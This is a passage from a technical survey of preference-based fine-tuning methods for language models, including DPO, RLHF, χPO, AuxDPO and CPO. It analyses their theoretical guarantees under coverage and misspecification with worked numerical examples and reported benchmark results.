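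Zhan and colleagues also prove that coverage must hold for whole responses. If a policy makes each of 100 tokens 1.1 times as likely as the reference policy does, it looks well covered at every step, but the whole response is about 13,800 times as likely. When labellers compare whole responses, some problems have good per-step coverage, but no method can shrink its worst-case gap on them, however many comparisons it gets.

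Their search for a policy is computationally hard in general. For each candidate policy, it has to find the worst reward function that still fits the data, and with neural networks the searches over policies and rewards are both non-convex. Their proposed practical version turns the limit on likelihood into a penalty. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the same problem with general function classes for rewards and transitions, and also starts from a maximum-likelihood reward model.

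### DPO with an added supervised loss

A penalised search of this kind leads to a method that is easy to run. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) scores each policy π by the minimum, over reward functions r, of

η·(E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + L(r).

L(r) is RLHF's reward loss, E_base is an average over a baseline policy's responses, and η sets the strength of the pessimism. The method would choose the policy with the highest score.

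The problem becomes much easier if the order is reversed, so that the reward function r is chosen first and the policy is then optimised for it. The optimal policy for r has the closed form π_r, and substituting it into the bracket leaves −β times the average of log(π_r/π_ref) over the baseline's responses. Minimising over r then means minimising DPO's loss plus an ordinary supervised loss on those responses.

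The two orders are equivalent if the reward class is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. For policies, this means the class must contain the normalised geometric mean of any two members. Neural networks of a fixed size don't generally satisfy this. According to Huang and colleagues, the guarantee for the original order holds for general reward classes, but the one for the supervised version requires convexity. They add that Cen and colleagues proved a similar result in 2024 for linear models, which are convex.

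Huang and colleagues show that the condition matters using an example with four responses. The reference policy gives a safe response S a probability of 1/2, two rare responses T and U a probability of 1/(2n) each, and a filler response F the remaining probability. The reward class contains two functions, both of which give S a reward of 0.5 and F a reward of 0. The true function gives T a reward of 1 and U a reward of 0, and the other function swaps these two rewards.

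With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 13.5% chance that neither T nor U appears in the data. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well. The supervised loss doesn't distinguish between them either, because T and U are equally likely under the reference policy. If the method selects the wrong function, the resulting policy gives U a probability of 95.7% at β = 0.05. The policy's value is then 0.02, compared with 0.5 for always answering S.

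A convex class would also contain the average of the two functions, which gives S, T and U a reward of 0.5 each. This average fits the data just as well and is the minimiser in the reversed problem. The resulting policy answers S 99.8% of the time, and its gap to always answering S is below 0.0001.

### The chi-squared penalty

χPO applies pessimism without searching over reward functions. Huang and colleagues start from the fact that a reward model's error on a policy's responses is at most about √C(π)·ε, where ε is the root mean square error on pairs from the reference policy and C(π) is the policy's average probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence from the reference is (C(π) − 1)/2, so penalising it penalises the same quantity that controls the error.

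The KL penalty doesn't track the error in this way. In the example with n = 1,000, a policy that always answers U has C(π) = 2,000. If ε = 0.01 and β = 0.01, its error is at most 0.45, while its KL penalty is 0.076 and its chi-squared penalty is about 10.

To turn the penalty into a loss on comparisons, χPO replaces the logarithm in DPO's implicit reward with the link function

φ(z) = z + log z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

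The implicit reward is therefore β·φ(z). χPO also clips the difference between two implicit rewards to the range [−2·R_max, 2·R_max], where R_max is the largest true reward. The loss is otherwise the same as DPO's.

The link is the derivative of (z − 1)²/2 + z·log z, which defines the chi-squared divergence plus the KL divergence. The KL part keeps every probability above zero. This matters for the earlier responses A, B and C, which have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and equal reference probabilities. At β = 0.5, the pure chi-squared optimum has ratios of 2.5, 0.5 and 0. Without the logarithm in the link, the implicit rewards of B and C differ by 0.5 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.25, although the true difference is 1. The optimal policy therefore doesn't reproduce the labellers' preferences, so fitting a policy to those preferences won't produce it.

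With the logarithm, a small probability can represent an arbitrarily low reward. The optimal probabilities become 0.655, 0.276 and 0.069, and every implicit reward difference is correct. The logarithm can have any positive weight up to 1 without changing the guarantee.

The mixed penalty also limits how far the optimum can move from the reference. For rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible ratio for any response is as follows.

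| β | KL penalty: e^(1/β) | Mixed penalty, exact limit | Simple bound: 1 + 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 8.8 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 18.1 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 96.4 | 101 |

The limits are reached, or nearly reached, when a very rare response has a reward of 1 and all others have 0. The rewards of very rare responses are also the hardest to estimate from the data.

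### The same mistake under the two penalties

The example with S, T, U and F shows the effect of this limit. Suppose n = 1,000 and training has selected the wrong reward function. The gaps below are in plain value, relative to always answering S.

| β | KL: probability of U | KL: gap | Mixed: probability of U | Mixed: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | 0.957 | 0.478 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
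| 0.1 | 0.128 | 0.067 | 0.003 | 0.022 |
| 0.145 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.189 | 0.001 | 0.218 |

Both penalties do badly when β is large, because the policy stays near the reference and answers F too often. As β falls, the KL policy moves almost all its probability to U before it can benefit from the lower bias. The mixed penalty is still effective at β = 0.05, where its gap is a tenth of KL's smallest gap in the table.

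The KL policy is better at some values of β, so comparing the penalties at a single β can be misleading. KL also avoids failing completely here if β is chosen well. Its gap shrinks like 1/√n when β = 1/log n, which is 0.145 here.

Huang and colleagues show that raising β does not solve this problem when there is a second prompt, on which S is better than every other response by only log 2/(2·log n), or 0.05 at n = 1,000. A β high enough to avoid U on the first prompt is too high to favour S strongly on the second. With probability at least 0.06, the gap is at least of order 1/log n for every β, while χPO's is of order 1/√n. Halving a gap of order 1/log n requires squaring the number of comparisons. However, the proved lower bound is only 0.006 at n = 1,000, so the difference in rates matters mainly on large datasets.

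DPO and KL-penalised RLHF have the same solutions in this example because their model classes match. The failure therefore comes from the KL penalty, whether or not there is a separate reward model.

### χPO's guarantee

The theorem assumes policy realisability for the mixed objective at the chosen β, and implicit reward differences of at most V_max. Let

E = V_max²·e^(4·R_max)·log(|Π|/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, and for every comparator π_c at once, the plain gap is at most of order

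√(C(π_c)·E) + β·C(π_c) + E/β.

The first term comes from reward error on the comparator's responses. The second is the bias from penalising the comparator. The third limits the effect of overestimating the trained policy, and its proof uses pessimism. The error on the trained policy's responses grows like √C(π̂), while the penalty grows like C(π̂), so the error minus the penalty can't exceed a multiple of E/β, however poorly the data cover π̂.

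The following figures use E = 0.0001 and ignore the unspecified constant.

| β | Reward error, C(π_c) = 2 | Bias | Overestimation | Total, C(π_c) = 2 | Total, C(π_c) = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.100 | 0.116 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.044 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.215 | 10.1 |

When E = 0.0001, the best β is √(E/C(π_c)), which is 0.007 for the first comparator and 0.001 for the second. Setting β to √E, or 0.01, requires no knowledge of the comparator. Reaching this E with R_max = 1, V_max = 2, a million policies and δ = 0.05 takes about 37 million comparisons.

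The limit on implicit rewards implies that no policy in the class has a probability ratio much above V_max/β, so the data already cover every policy to some extent. This may seem to assume part of the result. Huang and colleagues answer that the mixed optimum satisfies a limit of this kind anyway, so removing policies that violate it loses nothing in principle. A class for DPO can't be restricted in the same way, because it has to contain the KL optimum, whose ratio can be as large as e^(R_max/β). The theorem is also stronger than the limit alone would give, since using only V_max/β in the shared proof leads to a rate of n^(−1/3) at best, compared with 1/√n.

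χPO's bound is looser than Zhan and colleagues' in its constants. For R_max = 2 and V_max = 4, χPO's factor V_max·e^(2·R_max) is 218, while κ is 9.5. Ignoring unspecified constants and differences in coverage, χPO's bound requires about 500 times as many comparisons. These are both upper bounds, so the difference may come from the proof.

RLHF can have the same kind of guarantee. Huang and colleagues analyse a version that fits a reward model and then maximises its reward minus a smoothed chi-squared penalty. Its bound depends on R_max instead of V_max because an explicit reward model's output is easy to limit. The bound also has extra terms for the number of unlabelled prompts used in the policy stage and for any error in that stage. Under these assumptions, the choice of penalty matters more than the choice between RLHF and direct fitting.

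Covering a single policy can still be a demanding condition. By Jensen's inequality, C(π) is at least e^K for a policy whose KL divergence from the reference is K. A comparator with a KL divergence of 27.1, the same as the smaller HyPO model's, has a coverage coefficient of at least about 6 × 10¹¹, and no existing preference dataset is large enough to make the bound informative at that value. χPO's guarantee is therefore useful only for comparators within a few nats of the reference.

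### How KL-ball coverage fits in

Song and colleagues' result that RLHF needs only KL-ball coverage is compatible with the failure of KL above, because the KL ball can contain very poorly covered policies. In the example with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the policy that gives U a probability of 95.7% has a KL divergence of about 7.1 from the reference. This is well within the divergence of up to 40 that Song and colleagues allow when fitted rewards lie between −1 and 1.

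The ball also contains the policy that always answers U, so the ball's coverage coefficient is 2n. The squared reward error shrinks like 1/n, but multiplying it by 2n leaves a constant. RLHF's guarantee therefore holds in this example, but its bound doesn't shrink as n grows. χPO's bound uses the coverage coefficient of the policy that always answers S, which is 2 for every n.

The example's reference policy changes with n, making T and U rarer as the dataset grows. For a fixed reference policy, the ball's coefficient does not change with n, so Song and colleagues' bound for RLHF shrinks with more data, although it may require far more comparisons than χPO's.

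### Results on TL;DR

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the TL;DR summarisation data, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the model's summaries of 512 posts against the summaries in the dataset. The figures are mean win rates over three seeds, with standard errors in brackets.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% (1.3) | 55.8% (2.1) |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% (0.6) | 50.3% (0.8) |
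| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% (1.6) | 38.0% (0.7) |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% (1.6) | 14.7% (3.9) |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% (2.3) | 3.4% (1.5) |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% (0.8) | 0.5% (0.2) |

At the standard setting in the first row, the methods did about equally well. χPO lost much less when training ran longer or β was too low, and it stayed closer to the reference policy at the same β. But it still lost 8.5 points between one and four epochs at β = 0.05, so the penalty didn't remove the problem entirely.

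The experiments used a variant of the method in the theorem. Large probability ratios made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues used a link of the form z^α + γ·log z, with clipping, and searched over α and γ for χPO. The listed settings appear to be values of 1 + α, in which case five of the six χPO results used α = 1/4 and one used the chi-squared value, α = 1. Huang and colleagues state that smaller values of α have similar guarantees with slower rates, but they don't write out the proof.

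Near the reference policy, a link of this form acts like DPO's with β multiplied by α + γ. At β = 0.005 that factor was 0.35, so χPO penalized small departures from the reference less than DPO did. A larger effective β near the reference therefore can't explain χPO's much higher win rate at that β, but the clipping and the extra tuning may have contributed.

### Data from another model

χPO's guarantee doesn't cover comparisons between another model's responses. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study that case. They construct a problem with three responses in which the best response is common in the data and a poor one is rare. If the poor response appears once and wins by chance, training can overrate it. DPO, IPO and SimPO then have a plain gap above 0.15 with probability at least 0.099, whatever their settings, and so does χPO when β is at most 1/3.

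The number 0.099 is 1/e times 0.269. Here 0.269 is the chance that a response wins against one whose reward is higher by 1, and 1/e is approximately the chance that a response with a frequency of 1/n appears exactly once in n draws. This suggests that the rare response becomes rarer as the dataset grows, as in Huang and colleagues' example. Unlike that example, this one doesn't depend on how a method breaks ties between the rewards of unseen responses. Rashidinejad and Tian consider it more realistic because gradient training wouldn't normally change a parameter that has no data.

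In another constructed problem, the reference policy is already the best in its class, but its preferred response is rare in the data and loses by chance. Training then makes the policy worse by more than 0.1, with the same minimum probability. This result applies to DPO with a supervised loss and the other four methods, provided β is at most 1 for χPO and meets a similar limit for IPO. When the reference policy produces the data, its coverage is 1, so a pessimistic guarantee ensures that training does little harm. When another model produces the data, the reference policy may be poorly covered, and the guarantee no longer ensures this.

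Rashidinejad and Tian propose a method for each problem. The first, POWER, combines a search for the least favourable reward with a weighted entropy term, and it provably competes with the best policy that the data cover, whichever model produced the data. The second changes the preference labels during training so that untrustworthy comparisons have less and less effect. Together, the methods improved on DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, another automated chat benchmark.

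## Comparing methods when the models cannot represent the answer

Most of the guarantees so far assume realisability, meaning that the reward class contains the true reward or the policy class contains the optimal policy. A network of limited size may satisfy neither condition, and collecting more data does not fix this misspecification. It affects RLHF and DPO differently because RLHF fits a reward model to the comparisons, while DPO fits the policy itself. The two methods can therefore produce different results even with unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation.

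### The four cases

Shi and colleagues compare the methods' regularised values in that idealised setting.

| | Policy class contains π*_β | Policy class does not contain π*_β |
|---|---|---|
| Reward class contains the true reward | Both methods reach π*_β | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, and DPO may not |
| Reward class does not contain the true reward | DPO reaches π*_β, and RLHF may not | Either method may be better |

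If the reward class contains the true reward, RLHF learns it from unlimited comparisons. Its policy stage then maximises J_β over the available policies, so no method restricted to the same policies can achieve a higher J_β. DPO instead picks the policy whose implicit rewards best predict the labels. When no available policy predicts them perfectly, the one DPO picks may not have the highest J_β.

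If the policy class contains π*_β, DPO finds it, because that policy predicts the labels perfectly. If the reward class cannot represent the true reward, RLHF maximises J_β for the wrong reward.

Shi and colleagues illustrate both failures with an example that has three responses. G and H have a true reward of 1, P has a true reward of 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3. P's feature vector is halfway between those of G and H, so a linear reward must give P the average of the rewards it gives G and H, and a log-linear policy must give P the average of their log-ratios.

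Suppose only the policy has to respect this constraint. Labellers treat G and H alike, so DPO gives them equal log-ratios, and the constraint then forces P to have the same log-ratio. DPO therefore returns the reference policy at every temperature. RLHF uses the true reward, and at a low temperature it puts nearly all the probability on one of G and H, which are equally good, because this is the only way to avoid P. If instead only the reward has to respect the constraint, the best-fitting reward is the same for all three responses, so RLHF returns the reference policy, while DPO finds π*_β. At β = 0.1, the regularised values are as follows.

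| Constraint applies to | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| The policy only | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| The reward only | 0.667 | 0.959 |
| Both | 0.667 | 0.667 |

RLHF's advantage in the second row disappears when the temperature β exceeds 1/3. The KL penalty for favouring G then outweighs the benefit, so RLHF also returns the reference policy.

### When both classes are inadequate

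The last row illustrates a general result. If the reward class and the policies' implicit rewards are the same set of functions, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy even when that set doesn't contain the true reward. In practice, the two sets don't usually match. Shi and colleagues point to an early OpenAI system that paired a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

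Whether the policy class or the reward class is larger, Shi and colleagues construct examples in which RLHF does better and others in which DPO does. In one example with a larger policy class, the only available reward function gives G a reward of 0.1, H −0.1 and P 0, so it wrongly ranks H below P. RLHF still gets a value of 0.729 at β = 0.1, compared with 0.667 for DPO, because moving towards G happens to help.

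In another example, the reward class is the larger of the two, but RLHF performs worse because it fits a reward twice as large as the true one and overshoots. The difference in regularised value is only about 0.000005, which is enough to prove that RLHF can perform worse but too small to matter to a developer.

The outcome is hard to predict because neither method's fitting criterion matches its goal. Shi and colleagues show that improving J_β amounts to reducing the squared error in reward differences on pairs of the trained policy's own responses. Maximum likelihood instead reduces errors in preference probabilities on the pairs in the dataset. An adequate class can bring both errors to zero, but an inadequate one can reduce some errors only by increasing others, and maximum likelihood may reduce the wrong ones. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons during training, can outperform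 both methods when the reward and policy classes match, but it can also fail to improve on ordinary DPO when only the policy class is inadequate.

### Why a policy has more to represent

A reward model scores finished responses, while a language model has to choose each token before it knows what will follow. For the optimal policy, the probability of the next token is proportional to

π_ref(token | text so far) · exp(q(token)/β).

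For the last token, q is the reward of the complete response. For an earlier token,

q(token) = β log E[exp(q(next token)/β)],

with the next token drawn from the reference policy. This q is a value function. It summarises the rewards of all the ways in which the reference policy might continue, with extra weight on the good ones.

For example, let β = 1 and suppose a response starts with token X or Y, which the reference policy picks equally often. A response starting with X receives a reward of 2 or 0, and one starting with Y always receives 1.

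| Reference probability of the good continuation after X | q(X) | q(Y) | Optimal probability of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.434 | 1 | 0.607 |
| 0.1 | 0.494 | 1 | 0.376 |

The rewards are the same in both rows, so one reward model works for both. The optimal policy differs because X is a worse start when the reference policy rarely finds the good continuation. Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size, and that this is why developers can get acceptable results with a small reward model but not with a small policy.

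Like DPO's policy, RLHF's final policy has to represent the value function. RLHF learns it in the policy stage from responses that the model generates and the reward model scores, which requires computation but no labels, whereas DPO has to learn it from the comparisons.

### How much a sparse reward helps

The value function also explains the gap in data efficiency between the methods. In the two-token task described earlier, the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. Shi and colleagues choose the second token's features so that the value function adds a dense vector to the sparse reward vector. The reward model then has k nonzero parameters to estimate, while the DPO policy has d. The proof fixes the second token's parameters at their correct values. The squared-error rates given earlier, k·log(d)/n for the reward model and d/n for DPO, differ by a factor of about d/(k·log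 d). With d = 10,000, the natural log and all constants equal to 1, this factor is about 1,086/k.

| k | Share of features that matter | DPO's error divided by the reward model's |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10.9 |
| 420 | 4.2% | 2.6 |
| 500 | 5% | 2.2 |
| 750 | 7.5% | 1.4 |

Shi and colleagues cite an empirical finding that an effective reward model, fitted on top of a frozen network, used 4.2% to 7.5% of the network's features. At that level, the advantage is about a factor of two, which the unknown constants could cancel. For a fixed share of features, the factor also falls as d grows.

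DPO's lower bound applies only once n is at least of order d², which is 100 million comparisons here. With that many comparisons and k = 500, the two errors are 0.0001 and 0.00005, so both methods estimate the rewards on the training pairs almost exactly. The weaker bound for the computationally efficient reward estimator is larger than d/n whenever DPO's lower bound applies, so the proof can't show whether DPO or that estimator has the smaller error, however large n is.

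The lower bound also treats the dense vector as unknown, although the reference policy and the second token's features determine it. A DPO learner that computed this vector in advance could search for a sparse remainder, and would then achieve the reward model's rate by a lemma in the same proof. For long responses, computing the vector would require summing over every possible continuation, so DPO's obstacle is partly computational.

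Swamy and colleagues generalize this argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. A reward model is computed from the comparisons, so it can't contain more information about preferences than they do, and it isn't obvious why fitting one should ever help. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the paper's hypothesis is that judging a response is often simpler than producing one. If the true reward is simple and simple rewards take less data to learn, fitting a reward first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

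Suppose there are 1,000 simple rewards and a million policies. The number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the class size, which is 6.9 for the rewards and 13.8 for the policies, so the reward model needs about half as many. Swamy and colleagues' equivalence theorem implies that DPO would need no more comparisons than RLHF if it could search only the 1,000 policies that correspond to simple rewards, but that set is hard to specify for a language model. Their experiments support the hypothesis that rewards are simpler than policies, but this depends on the task and does not follow from the theorem. The hypothesis would fail on a task where recognising a good response is as hard as writing one.

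### Tests on GPT-2-Large

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases on GPT-2-Large (774 million parameters), using prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. An existing harmlessness model served as the true reward, and RLHF used it directly in the cases with an adequate reward model. For the inadequate reward model, they trained only the last block and the output layer of a network on the comparisons. They trained the whole policy when it was meant to be adequate and froze the first half of its blocks when it was not. They used online DPO and ran every experiment with three random seeds.

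| Reward model | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | RLHF's advantage grew when the rewards were scaled up from 0.4 to 4 times their size |
| Adequate | Inadequate | RLHF did better |
| Inadequate | Adequate | DPO did better |
| Inadequate | Inadequate | DPO did better |

The middle two rows agree with the theory. The first row doesn't refute it, because the theory's equality assumes exact optimisation. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to online DPO's training objective, which departs further from J_β when rewards are large. In the last row, they suggest that the reward model was too weak. Giving RLHF the true reward goes further than "adequate" requires, because it also removes all error from finite data. Nobody knows whether the fully trained network could represent π*_β.

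A separate experiment compared the accuracy of an ordinary reward model and DPO's implicit reward after training on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. The reward model did better as the data became scarcer, for labels of both overall quality and safety. This fits the claim that reward learning needs less data. But it can't confirm the sparsity theorem, because the experiment didn't measure sparsity, and even the 1,280 features of GPT-2-Large's last layer would put d² at 1.6 million comparisons.

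### DPO as a weighted projection

The examples with G, H and P leave DPO at the reference policy, which is disappointing but harmless. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that an inadequate policy class can also make DPO do damage. With unlimited labels, they write DPO's objective as minimising

Σ n(y, y′) · KL( p⋆(y ≻ y′) ‖ p_π(y ≻ y′) ).

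Here n(y, y′) is the number of comparisons between responses y and y′, p⋆ is the labellers' preference probability, and p_π is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards predict. The KL divergence is between the distributions of a single vote under p⋆ and p_π. DPO therefore projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express.

If some policy matches every preference, the sum can reach zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, the counts determine which preferences the policy matches.

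Their example has a best, a middle and a worst response, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a uniform reference policy. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. It can make the best response more likely than the middle one, or the reverse, but it can't raise both relative to the worst. Gopalan and colleagues analyse large β, where the policy stays near the reference, but the DPO solution is also easy to calculate at β = 1.

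| Pairs compared | θ | Probability of the best response | J | J_β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only middle and worst | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| All three equally often | −0.43 | 0.48 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Only best and middle | −0.50 | 0.51 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Only best and worst | −2.00 | 0.87 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| (Highest J_β in the class) | −1.00 | 0.66 | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| (Reference policy) | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

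The first row shows DPO failing. DPO correctly learns that the middle response beats the worst, but it can only express this by raising the probability of the middle response at the expense of the best one. The trained policy then ranks the middle response first, and its expected reward falls below that of the reference policy it started from. RLHF with the true reward can't do worse than the reference policy, because that policy is in the policy class and has zero KL penalty.

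Poor coverage doesn't explain the failure, since every response has a reference probability of 1/3, so the global coverage coefficient is only 3. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' guarantee under global coverage, because that guarantee also assumes that the implicit reward has small error on pairs from the reference policy, and no policy in this example satisfies that assumption.

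The failing row requires a very unbalanced dataset. Two independent draws from the uniform reference policy would give the second row, where DPO improves on the reference. But balanced data do not guarantee an improvement in general. Suppose the rewards are 10, 1 and 0 and the policy gives the three responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(3θ) and 1. With equal counts and β = 1, DPO gives θ = 0.055, which lowers the expected reward from 3.67 to 3.63. The expected reward falls because the logistic function compresses the large advantage of the first response much more than the small advantage of the second.

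### The AuxDPO remedy

Gopalan and colleagues base their remedy on the fact that, near the reference policy, RLHF's policy stage responds to only part of the reward. In their example, adding the same amount to the rewards of the best and middle responses has no first-order effect on this stage, because no policy in the class can raise both their probabilities at once.

AuxDPO adds an adjustable offset to each response's implicit reward, and allows only offsets that would have no effect in the policy stage. With β = 1, θ = −0.5 and an offset of 1.5 for both the best and middle responses, the implicit rewards plus offsets are 2, 1 and 0, so the model reproduces every preference exactly. How often each pair is compared no longer affects the answer, provided the comparisons link the best and middle responses, directly or through the worst. If nearly all the comparisons are between middle and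 worst, AuxDPO has the right target but very little data about θ. The solution has a J_β of 1.12, slightly below the best value of 1.15, because AuxDPO relies on an approximation that becomes exact only as β grows.

For language models, AuxDPO trains an offset for each of the two responses in each of the n comparisons. Each offset is multiplied by the gradient of its response's log-probability, and a penalty pushes the average of these products toward zero. Gopalan and colleagues note that n is usually much smaller than the number of model parameters. In that case the 2n gradients are usually linearly independent, so the average can be exactly zero only if every offset is zero. Strictly requiring a zero average would then turn AuxDPO back into DPO. The offsets' effect in practice must therefore depend on how weak the penalty is. The theory, which has one offset for every possible response,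 doesn't cover this.

AuxDPO did better than DPO in all the reported comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro was as follows.

| Training data | DPO | IPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the benchmark itself | 46.6% | 47.2% | 52.0% |
| UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset | 27.1% | 31.7% | 39.3% |

The untrained model scored 25.4%. IPO beat AuxDPO in one of the 12 settings on a different measure, whether the model scores the right answer higher than a wrong one. The experiments don't include RLHF, so they don't test the claim that AuxDPO matches it. An accuracy gain also doesn't show that the constraint on the offsets caused it.

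### Which class is misspecified

Shi and colleagues and Gopalan and colleagues use "misspecification" for different classes, so their results about DPO don't conflict. Shi and colleagues prove that when the class of separate reward models is inadequate, RLHF may not reach π*_β but DPO does, because it doesn't use those models. Gopalan and colleagues find that DPO has no guarantee when the set of the policies' implicit rewards is inadequate.

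The second condition is equivalent to having an inadequate policy class, because only π*_β has an implicit reward that matches the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues' example therefore belongs in the top right cell of the table of four cases, where RLHF has the advantage. Nika and colleagues' finding that DPO can avoid RLHF's approximation error assumes that the policy class contains π*_β, so it belongs in the bottom left cell.

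Which method to prefer depends on whether the policy class or the reward class is misspecified. The token-level argument suggests that the policy class is more often the inadequate one when the two networks are of similar size, though a much smaller reward model could reverse that. It is hard to check whether either class is adequate, because that depends on a true reward that nobody observes.

### A proposed condition on the reference policy

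Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the equivalence needs a further condition even when the models are adequate. For every pair in the data, with y_w the preferred response, they require

log π_ref(y_w) − log π_ref(y_l) > −(r⋆(y_w) − r⋆(y_l))/β.

By the closed form, this condition requires π*_β to give the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. The condition fails when the reference policy strongly favours the worse response, because the KL penalty then keeps the optimal policy favouring it too. Yang and colleagues state that RLHF and DPO optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the condition holds for all pairs.

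A single pair of responses is enough to test this. Let β = 1, let the rewards be 1 and 0, and let the reference policy give the better response a probability of 0.119, which is a log-odds of −2. The condition fails because −2 is below −1. RLHF's optimum has a log-odds of −2 + 1 = −1, so it gives the better response a probability of 0.269. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers choose the better response in 73.1% of comparisons. DPO's expected loss is therefore lowest when the implicit reward difference is 1, which gives the same policy as RLHF.

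Yang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by changing the labels partway through the proof. They use Bradley-Terry probabilities to show that the condition is sufficient, but to show that it is necessary, they count only the loss on comparisons that the better response wins. They observe that raising that response's probability above the RLHF optimum lowers this loss. In the example, moving the implicit reward difference from 1 to 1.5 lowers it from 0.313 to 0.201, but it would fall whether or not the condition held. When the other 26.9% of the labels are included, the same change raises the expected loss from 0.582 to 0.605. With Bradley-Terry labels, adequate models and full coverage, RLHF and DPO share an optimum for any reference policy.

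If every comparison has one fixed winner, both methods push the winner's probability towards one, as with the unanimous labels discussed earlier. Their results differ in the proof because the proof assumes that RLHF has the true reward and DPO has only the winners.

The condition does identify cases where the optimal policy for J_β still prefers the worse response. Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. In their data the reward term averages only 0.20, while the reference log-ratios have a standard deviation of 46.7, so the result mostly reflects which response is more probable under the reference model. At that β, a reward term of 0.20 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, or a preference rate of 50.5% under the Bradley-Terry model. That rate is implausibly close to indifference, which suggests that the reward scores are not on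 the Bradley-Terry scale.

Their alternative, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a bonus to RLHF's objective for preferring the winner. The resulting loss is DPO's with a margin subtracted from the implicit reward difference:

γ·(1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l)).

Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough γ makes the optimal policy prefer the better response in every pair. In the single-pair example, their formula requires a margin of 1. But the loss subtracts the margin from whichever response wins, which is the worse one in 26.9% of comparisons. With a margin of 1, the optimal policy has a log-odds of −0.35, so it still prefers the worse response. Reversing the preference takes a margin of about 1.41.

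A policy that gives the two responses equal probability has a higher plain value than RLHF's optimum (0.5 against 0.269) but a lower regularised value (0.066 against 0.186). Its regularised value is also below the reference policy's 0.119. CPO therefore optimises a different objective from J_β and doesn't correct a failure to maximise J_β. For this pair, RLHF or DPO would reach the same policy if the developer lowered β from 1 to 0.5.

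The margin formula also needs rescaling before it can apply to long responses, because it uses inverse probabilities. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the response has a probability of about 10^(−30). With γ = 0.25, the value used in the main experiments, the margin is then above 10^29. A second version avoids inverse probabilities by imposing the preference as a hard constraint, but Yang and colleagues did not test it.

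In their experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO. The difference was much larger after they deliberately worsened the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses.

| Share of the data used to worsen the reference | Pairs violating the condition | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
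| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

These results show that staying close to a bad reference policy hurts performance and that a margin can counteract this. They don't show that DPO and RLHF have different optima, because the experiments include no RLHF run from the same worsened reference. RLHF at the same temperature would also be pulled toward that reference. A comparison with DPO at a lower β would show how much of CPO's gain comes from the form of its margin and how much from moving further from the reference.

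## Comparing training on a fixed dataset with collecting new preferences

Most of the guarantees so far assume a dataset collected before training. A developer can also collect comparisons during training, on responses from the partly trained policy. This can fix poor coverage, because the data then include responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The bounds for such methods are hard to compare with those for a fixed dataset, because they measure different quantities and often limit the average gap over training instead of the gap of the final policy.

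### Two meanings of "online"

Some papers call a method "online" if it samples new responses during training, even when a fixed reward model scores them. Song and colleagues use the word this way for RLHF, which gets no new preference labels in their analysis. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* reserves it for methods that query people during training. By that definition, PPO with a fixed reward model is offline, and so is RSO, which generates responses, filters them with a reward model and runs DPO on the result. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, and Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, also use "online" to mean collecting new preference labels, though Xie and colleagues allow a larger language model to supply them.

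New responses scored by an existing reward model can't correct that model's mistakes as new labels can, but they may still help. RSO has outperformed DPO when both were trained on the same human labels, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* suggests this is because a reward model generalises better than a policy from the same number of comparisons.

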